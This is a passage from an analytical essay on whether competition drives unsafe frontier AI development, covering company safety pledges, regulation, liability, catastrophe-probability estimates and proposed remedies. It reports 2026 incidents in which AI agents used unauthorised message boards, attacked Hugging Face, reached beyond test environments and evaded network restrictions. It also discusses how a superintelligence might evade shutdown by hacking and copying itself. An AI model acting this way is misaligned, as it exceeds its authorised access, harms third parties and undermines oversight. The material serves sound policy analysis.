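Some experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People in such a game have no shareholders or regulators to answer to, so the experiment is little help in estimating how strong the effect is in a real company.

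*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is rational. According to the paper, supporters of racing think each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases several risks for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. This matters because enmity in the model is partly a belief about how bad losing would be. If company heads became convinced that losing was much better than a disaster, they would have less reason to cut safety, even with the same competitors.

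### Promises that depended on competitors

Anthropic's record is the best-documented test of whether a company can hold back on its own. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

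This is the Competition premise, stated by one of the competing companies. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected a race to the bottom, even though one had not yet forced it to.

The company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also wait if all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and it can't. The first promise closely resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. It offers no protection when two careless companies are level, which is when the model predicts the least safety.

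The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 this applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the company later broadened it. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a new level, since this would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise that nobody will honour. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends, to the whole industry, protecting models from theft by states.

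Critics were harsher in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development.

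Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it published a long explanation the same day. Williams and Freund have a better complaint, that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding and Anthropic never corrected them. The range of signatories is less impressive than it seems, because people who want AI sooner and people who want to stop it can both dislike Anthropic, for opposite reasons.

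Later that month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a company can slow down by itself for a while, but six weeks is a small test of the premise, since a company with any lead can delay briefly without losing it.

OpenAI's record also gives the premise some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. This fits the theory that competition makes companies careless, but executives in industries with little competition also ignore warnings.

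### How much computing power goes to safety

In June 2024 Hinton said that companies should devote 20 to 30% of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control, and that he didn't see them devoting anywhere close to that, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). As a rough comparison, Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

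Anthropic would have to more than triple that 6% share to reach the bottom of Hinton's range, and multiply it by five to reach the top. The real gap is larger, because Hinton was talking about all of a company's computing resources, and the 6% excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's chips, safety would get 3% of the total. On this evidence, Hinton was right about at least Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful.

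The figure covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, since a researcher who designs tests may need far fewer chips than one who trains new models. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its measurements would change if developers coordinated on pacing. That suggests competition affects how it divides its resources.

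The low share of compute spent on safety research matters only if a higher share would reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. These results rest on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

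Gan's model is more useful for showing that more safety doesn't have to mean less speed, as it does in the race model. If a company takes the chips for safety work from those serving customers, it reaches each level of capability on the same date as before. But it would serve its customers less well, and they could go to a competitor.

### The rules in December 2026

The main federal response to the year's incidents is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

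- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to make sure that their models don't hack other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

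The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside audits could reveal a lot, but the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model that an auditor finds dangerous.

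Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed Amodei's warnings as the work of "very negative forces", which fits his reluctance to go further. On the day of the signing he also vowed not to "stifle" AI. The White House's national policy framework for AI (White House, 2026) was still a proposal in July.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes these and an Illinois law as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei argues that stricter laws would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and legislators might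 have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

He now thinks transparency is not enough, and wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory tests by outsiders and the power to block a release. An airline can't fly an unsafe aircraft just because it has disclosed the fault, but the state laws have no equivalent rule for releasing an unsafe model.

In the European Union, the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is serious for someone whom a hiring program unfairly rejects, but it matters less to the argument about catastrophe, because these duties mostly concern AI in sensitive uses such as employment and credit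 rather than the training of frontier models.

Lobbying may help explain why the rules are light, but not all of it aims to weaken them. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, Constantin reports, while Amodei points to the state laws his company helped to pass. A leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill shows how these accounts could both be true. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft stronger in some ways than the rival Frontier Act and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing no bill. A company can sincerely want a national law and still gain from replacing several strict laws with a milder one.

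### Whether the market rewards safety

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In this race, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its competitors then copy it to attract employees and customers. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested".

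There is evidence that safety practices can spread among competing companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, according to Anthropic (2026), and some companies built comparable filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks, which also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and Europe.

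These practices spread when the burden of adopting them was fairly small. Anthropic says it could introduce its current safeguards without an unreasonable burden, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. In its latest policy, it promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the burden is no greater than it was for the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Reputation seems to work well for precautions that take little time, but the race model is about those that take a lot.

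Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He also admits to a tension in his strategy, because a company's example has more influence when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Hinton told Kennedy that it was good that Anthropic warned about the dangers, but he doubted its argument for carrying on in case China got there first.

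Voluntary promises have failed partly because of competition, but also because it is hard to tell how dangerous a model is. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, a problem it would have had even without competitors. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to prove that the risk is high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

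### Whether liability could do the work of regulation

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, even if no regulator inspects the company. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues asked governments to make developers liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. California sued OpenAI on similar grounds on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, every developer will have a stronger reason to contain its agents during tests, without a legislature first having to agree on a technical standard.

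Liability works best for harms that are small enough to pay for. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and an accident would cause $100 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the world $1 trillion on average. It saves the company at most $10 billion, because the company can't lose more than it has. The company would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on the precaution, even though it is worth fifty times that to the world. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be alive to sue.

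Court cases can also take years, during which a company may release several generations of models. Liability could still help with catastrophic risk if courts punish near misses, since the failures that cause small accidents may also cause large ones. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so the California case may show how willing courts are to punish near misses.

### Whether "unregulated" is accurate

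Laws already apply to AI development. Hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker used AI, and AI companies must obey the same consumer, employment and securities laws as everyone else. Frontier developers also have transparency duties under SB 53 and the European rules. The claim that there are no rules is false, and companies can easily answer it by saying they already comply with many.

Most of these laws, however, govern what happens after harm or what a company must disclose. For example, Basu, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic told investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Under securities law, this warning helps protect the company from a complaint that it hid the danger, but it doesn't oblige the company to reduce the danger.

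"Lightly regulated" fairly describes the part of the industry the argument is about. The state transparency laws do not require a company to prove that a frontier model is safe before training or releasing it, and the White House accord relies on companies' promises. Aircraft manufacturers also compete fiercely, but none can get ahead by skipping certification, because the same rule binds them all. Frontier AI companies can still gain time by skipping precautions, and Anthropic has said it can't promise to keep taking the most expensive ones alone.

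## How likely a catastrophe is, and how likely it must be to justify action

The first four premises are plausible, but none is certain. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, people either break the path to it into steps and multiply the probabilities, or ask many informed people for their guesses. The estimates range from well under 1% to more than 50%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The calculation behind Carlsmith's original figure of about 5% has six steps. Each percentage in the table is his estimate of the chance that a step comes true by 2070, given that all the earlier ones have.

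| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that looks attractive but would seek power | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
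| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith puts four of the six steps above 50%, but multiplying all six probabilities gives a small number. Someone who gave every step 90% would get 0.9⁶, or about 53%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

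Modest changes to the estimates are enough to raise the total above 10%, as he later did. Raising the third and fifth steps from 40% to 57% doubles the total. Someone who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two steps, and changes nothing else, also gets about 10%.

Carlsmith gave the fourth step a probability of only 65%, partly because he expected people to see smaller accidents first and respond to them. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, so the estimate should rise or fall depending on how companies and governments respond.

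### Why the product may be too low or too high

One complaint is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so the product falls as steps are added. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, whatever the facts are. People also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. By the fifth step, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage because people failed to control it, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. Carlsmith tried to correct for the number of steps by condensing the argument into three, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%. He got about 5% again, though he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

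His figure also covers only one route to disaster. Misuse, a coup or a gradual loss of influence could cause a catastrophe without any AI seeking power. If there were four independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 19%.

The opposite complaint is that vivid stories seem more likely than they are. A story often becomes more convincing as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument. He wrote that it seemed like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He added that he discusses these questions mostly with people who already worry about them.

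In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6%, using a multi-step calculation that allows for uncertainty about each step. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is very large. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of each step is 50%, so the average risk is 25%. But the true risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so three times out of four it is no more than 9%.

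This is a good reason to think we probably live in one of the safer worlds, but it does little to justify acting on the lower number, because nobody knows which world we are in. Similarly, if a quarter of an airline's planes had an 81% chance of crashing, passengers who didn't know which plane they would board would want to know the average risk across the fleet.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

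*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
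| Will they cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Will it happen because humans can't control advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. They disagreed about how fast AI should progress, with 35% saying slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future and 38% preferring faster progress.

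The third question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its outcome can't be more likely, yet it got the higher median. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the means differ by only about three percentage points. But the higher median is what one would expect if naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

Wording has changed other answers much more. Researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events gave about one in 15 million.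 AI researchers are more used to numbers, and wording may sway them less, but nobody has shown how much less.

Expertise in AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three.

Only 15% of the people invited took part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to answer. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", most participants were offered payment, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%.

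That last result is strong evidence that the headline figure didn't come from people already deeply worried about AI. It also means the figure deserves less weight, because people who have barely considered a question can offer little more than a first impression. The survey refutes the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the risk of extinction seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is near 5%.

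### Tournaments and panels

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to get more considered answers. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts for several months, with rewards for persuading one another.

The AI experts' median estimate for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds. In a later project, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI spent more time on the question. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the dispute were mainly about facts that one side had overlooked,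 months of discussion should have narrowed it more.

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and the survey was conducted three years before the incidents of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now regularly questions a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of extinction forecasts, is a co-author.

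The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The corresponding estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

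The first scenario leaves seventy years in which AI could still become very powerful, so the low figure suggests that the experts expect powerful AI either to arrive later and much more safely or not to arrive at all. Many of them wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, which supports the case for pacing. But the two scenarios may differ in other ways. The forecasts were also made before the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show whether it changed the experts' views.

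MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another recent study, reports much higher probabilities, but for catastrophes that can be much smaller. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged that 18 of them had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations took no additional precautions. The study's examples of a catastrophe include $100 billion of damage, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, by the figure Carlsmith uses). Many of these experts could therefore agree with the panel's 1% for an event that kills hundreds of millions.

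### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. A forecaster can also rely on a well-supported theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Estimates such as Hinton's 10 to 20% therefore rest on personal judgement.

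Forecasters' records can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks, even though a good record is the usual reason to trust someone's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

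The example is convincing about the difference between 1% and one in a million, but less convincing about larger risks. Under their formula, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/*m*⁴, where *m* is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report. If *m* were 20%, hundreds of forecasts might be enough. But they would show only that the forecaster exaggerates in general, and someone could be accurate about elections, for example, and still be wrong about AI.

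Forecasts of AI progress are a closer test of worried people's judgment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Worried people can evidently judge the pace of AI well, at least a year ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts are useful, but judging what a superintelligence would do takes a different skill.

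AI Impacts replies that policy decisions are bets on the future whether or not anyone estimates the probabilities. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. If no estimate of the risk is reliable, an estimate near zero isn't reliable either. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

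Their better argument is about legitimacy: a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who proposes a burdensome restriction has to justify it to the people it would burden. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This is a sensible place to start, but as a strict rule it gives existential risk no weight. It would rule out a measure that imposes a small burden if AI is safe and saves millions of lives if it isn't. Governments regularly pay for such precautions, including armies and vaccine stockpiles, without a reliable estimate of the chance of war or a pandemic.

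A low estimate of the risk is an argument against intervention only if it describes what would happen without intervention. Some estimates already factor in people's response to the danger. Astronomers who expected to deflect an asteroid could truthfully say that it would probably miss the Earth, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission.

### Safety limits in other industries

Other industries give a rough idea of how much risk people accept. American aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in a framework first developed for nuclear power stations, sets the limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and regards a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce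 it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, a 5% chance over the fifty years to 2070 would give each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it each year, ten times the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit but about fifty times the level the regulator regards as broadly acceptable. Even at the sceptical forecasters' estimate, this standard would require AI companies to reduce the risk where they reasonably can. In 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01%, which is below about one in a million a year if his figure covers a century.

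The comparison has limits. Aircraft makers can test parts thousands of times, but AI companies can't measure the chance of a takeover, so nobody could certify that a model met such a standard. The British figures also count each death the same whether an accident kills one person or everyone, while many people think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

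A safety limit leaves out most of what people would gain from AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for unusually fast growth. ‘The AI Dilemma’ explains and extends his model for readers who aren't economists.

In a simple version, using AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year, but each year also carries a chance δ of extinction. People can stop using AI whenever they like, which ends both the growth and the danger. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is then worth having as long as

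g > δ × v

or, equivalently, as long as *v* is less than *g*/δ. Suppose that growth is 10% a year, the annual risk is 1%, and *v* starts at 6. People should stop when *v* reaches 10. It rises as they get richer, because another car matters less to someone who has several, while they have more to lose by dying.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%. Nobody has observed how much a society would enjoy being 55 times richer, so economists can't easily say which assumption is better.

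This version also favours AI by assuming that growth ends forever when people stop using it. *'The AI Dilemma'* shows that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI, or if people can pause AI to work on safety and resume later.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much spending a given risk would justify. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next twenty years, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending removed the whole risk. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address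 a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

Spending might reduce the risk by much less than that. If it lowered the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth a tenth as much, about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones allows for this in a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion.

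His rule of thumb also gives a threshold for action. If removing one percentage point of risk is worth 5% of GDP a year for twenty years, a measure that costs 1% of GDP a year over the same period must remove at least a fifth of a point to be justified. The table applies this to three invented costs and two estimates of the total risk over the twenty years.

| Annual cost | Reduction needed | Share of a 5% risk | Share of a 0.38% risk |
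|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of GDP | 0.002 points | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 1% of GDP | 0.2 points | 4% | 53% |
| 5% of GDP | 1 point | 20% | Impossible |

A modest measure, such as a duty to report accidents, would be worthwhile on either estimate if it did even a little good. A drastic one might be justified at 5% but not at 0.38%. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a strong objection only to drastic measures. For modest ones, whether they would work at all matters more than which estimate is right.

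### Tiny chances of vast harm

Some people fear that this kind of reasoning could justify anything. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10¹⁶ future people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 10,000 lives lost on average. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. A government that reasoned this way might sacrifice almost everything its citizens have for a tiny reduction in risk. It would also have trouble choosing what to do, since nearly any action, including a ban on AI, has some small chance of causing or preventing a disaster.

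Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of vast future populations, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Counting only people alive today limits how much action a tiny risk can justify. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them amounts to about eight deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing that risk would be worth about $82 million to the entire world, which is too little to justify stopping an industry. A 1% chance amounts to 82 million deaths on average, so to dismiss the argument as a Pascal's wager, someone would first have to show that the risk is far below 1%.

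## Whether urgent intervention would reduce the risk

The Remedy premise is that intervening now would reduce the risk without sacrificing too much, and that intervening later would be too late. Either claim could be false. A law might slow down careful companies but not careless ones, or it might work just as well if governments passed it in 2030.

### Why the timing matters

The usual argument for regulating AI early is that a government can repeal a premature law and recover much of what was lost, but may be powerless to reverse a loss of control over AI. This difference is real, but smaller than the argument suggests, because laws and treaties are also hard to undo.

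Legislation is also slow. In June 2026 Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

Recursive self-improvement could leave even less time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) considers when a company that could have only one would choose AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers. All the forecasters, who work with the AI Futures Project, thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate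 that Anthropic's progress had doubled. That estimate is very uncertain, so the forecasts could return to later dates just as quickly.

How much warning people get also depends on how fast AI changes the world outside computers. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't worried think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, governments will have years to react after AGI arrives. But if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and decades of progress followed within a year or two, governments would have to prepare before it arrived.

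### Whether people could step in later

Critics often reply that AI can become dangerous only if people make a series of mistakes, each of which they could still avoid. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructs this objection and lists five checkpoints. People would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let the superintelligence gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

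Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" is simply "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people for energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

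Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the four later checkpoints would work. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money by trading, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they built it, and then all agree not to build it. When the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, no laboratory paused.

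This reply assumes a system that already has every ability it needs, while Richards and colleagues ask how it would gain those abilities with people watching. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more informative. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the company did not stop them before they attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September another agent evaded its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time an automatic monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and three minutes later a human team received the alert and stepped in, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

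The September case supports the critics, since people noticed the problem and acted. But they could only do so because somebody had installed a monitor that detected it. Later checkpoints therefore depend on earlier precautions, and the critics' objection is a better argument against drastic measures than against monitoring and outside inspection.

### What each remedy would do

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in this order. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

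His November essay outlines a law with five principles. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release.
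3. Evaluators work inside each company.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Other people want less than this, or much more.

| Remedy | Prominent supporters | What it would do | How it could fail |
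|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Hinton, Amodei | Make developers show that a model is safe before they sell it | The accident happens during training or testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, Altman | Let outsiders see and report what a company does | They find a danger but can't stop the company |
| A limit on self-improvement | Amodei, AI Futures Project | Delay the use of each new model in AI research | Research continues with the previous model |
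| Pacing by capability | Amodei, Altman | Tie each increase in capability to better safeguards | Nobody can measure capability or safety well enough |
| A pause | Christiano, AI Futures Project | Stop research on more capable AI for a time | Companies or countries outside the pause catch up |
| An international halt | Yudkowsky, Soares | Stop the development of superintelligence everywhere | A state refuses or cheats, and enforcement leads to war |

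Hinton wants independent experts to assess a developer's evidence of safety before a model goes on sale, as they do with medicines, according to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026). But he acknowledges that an AI model, unlike a medicine in a warehouse, can do damage as soon as its developer runs it for testing. A law that applied only to releases would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's second principle avoids this gap by including training and internal use.

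Regulators would still need to know what counts as safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but says it is difficult to make this as rigorous as the documentation used in aviation or nuclear power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their profits against public safety.

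Embedded evaluators would not slow AI research by themselves, but the other remedies need them because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company is keeping to a limit. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. Supervisors were also working inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so access is not enough; somebody also has to act on what the evaluators find.

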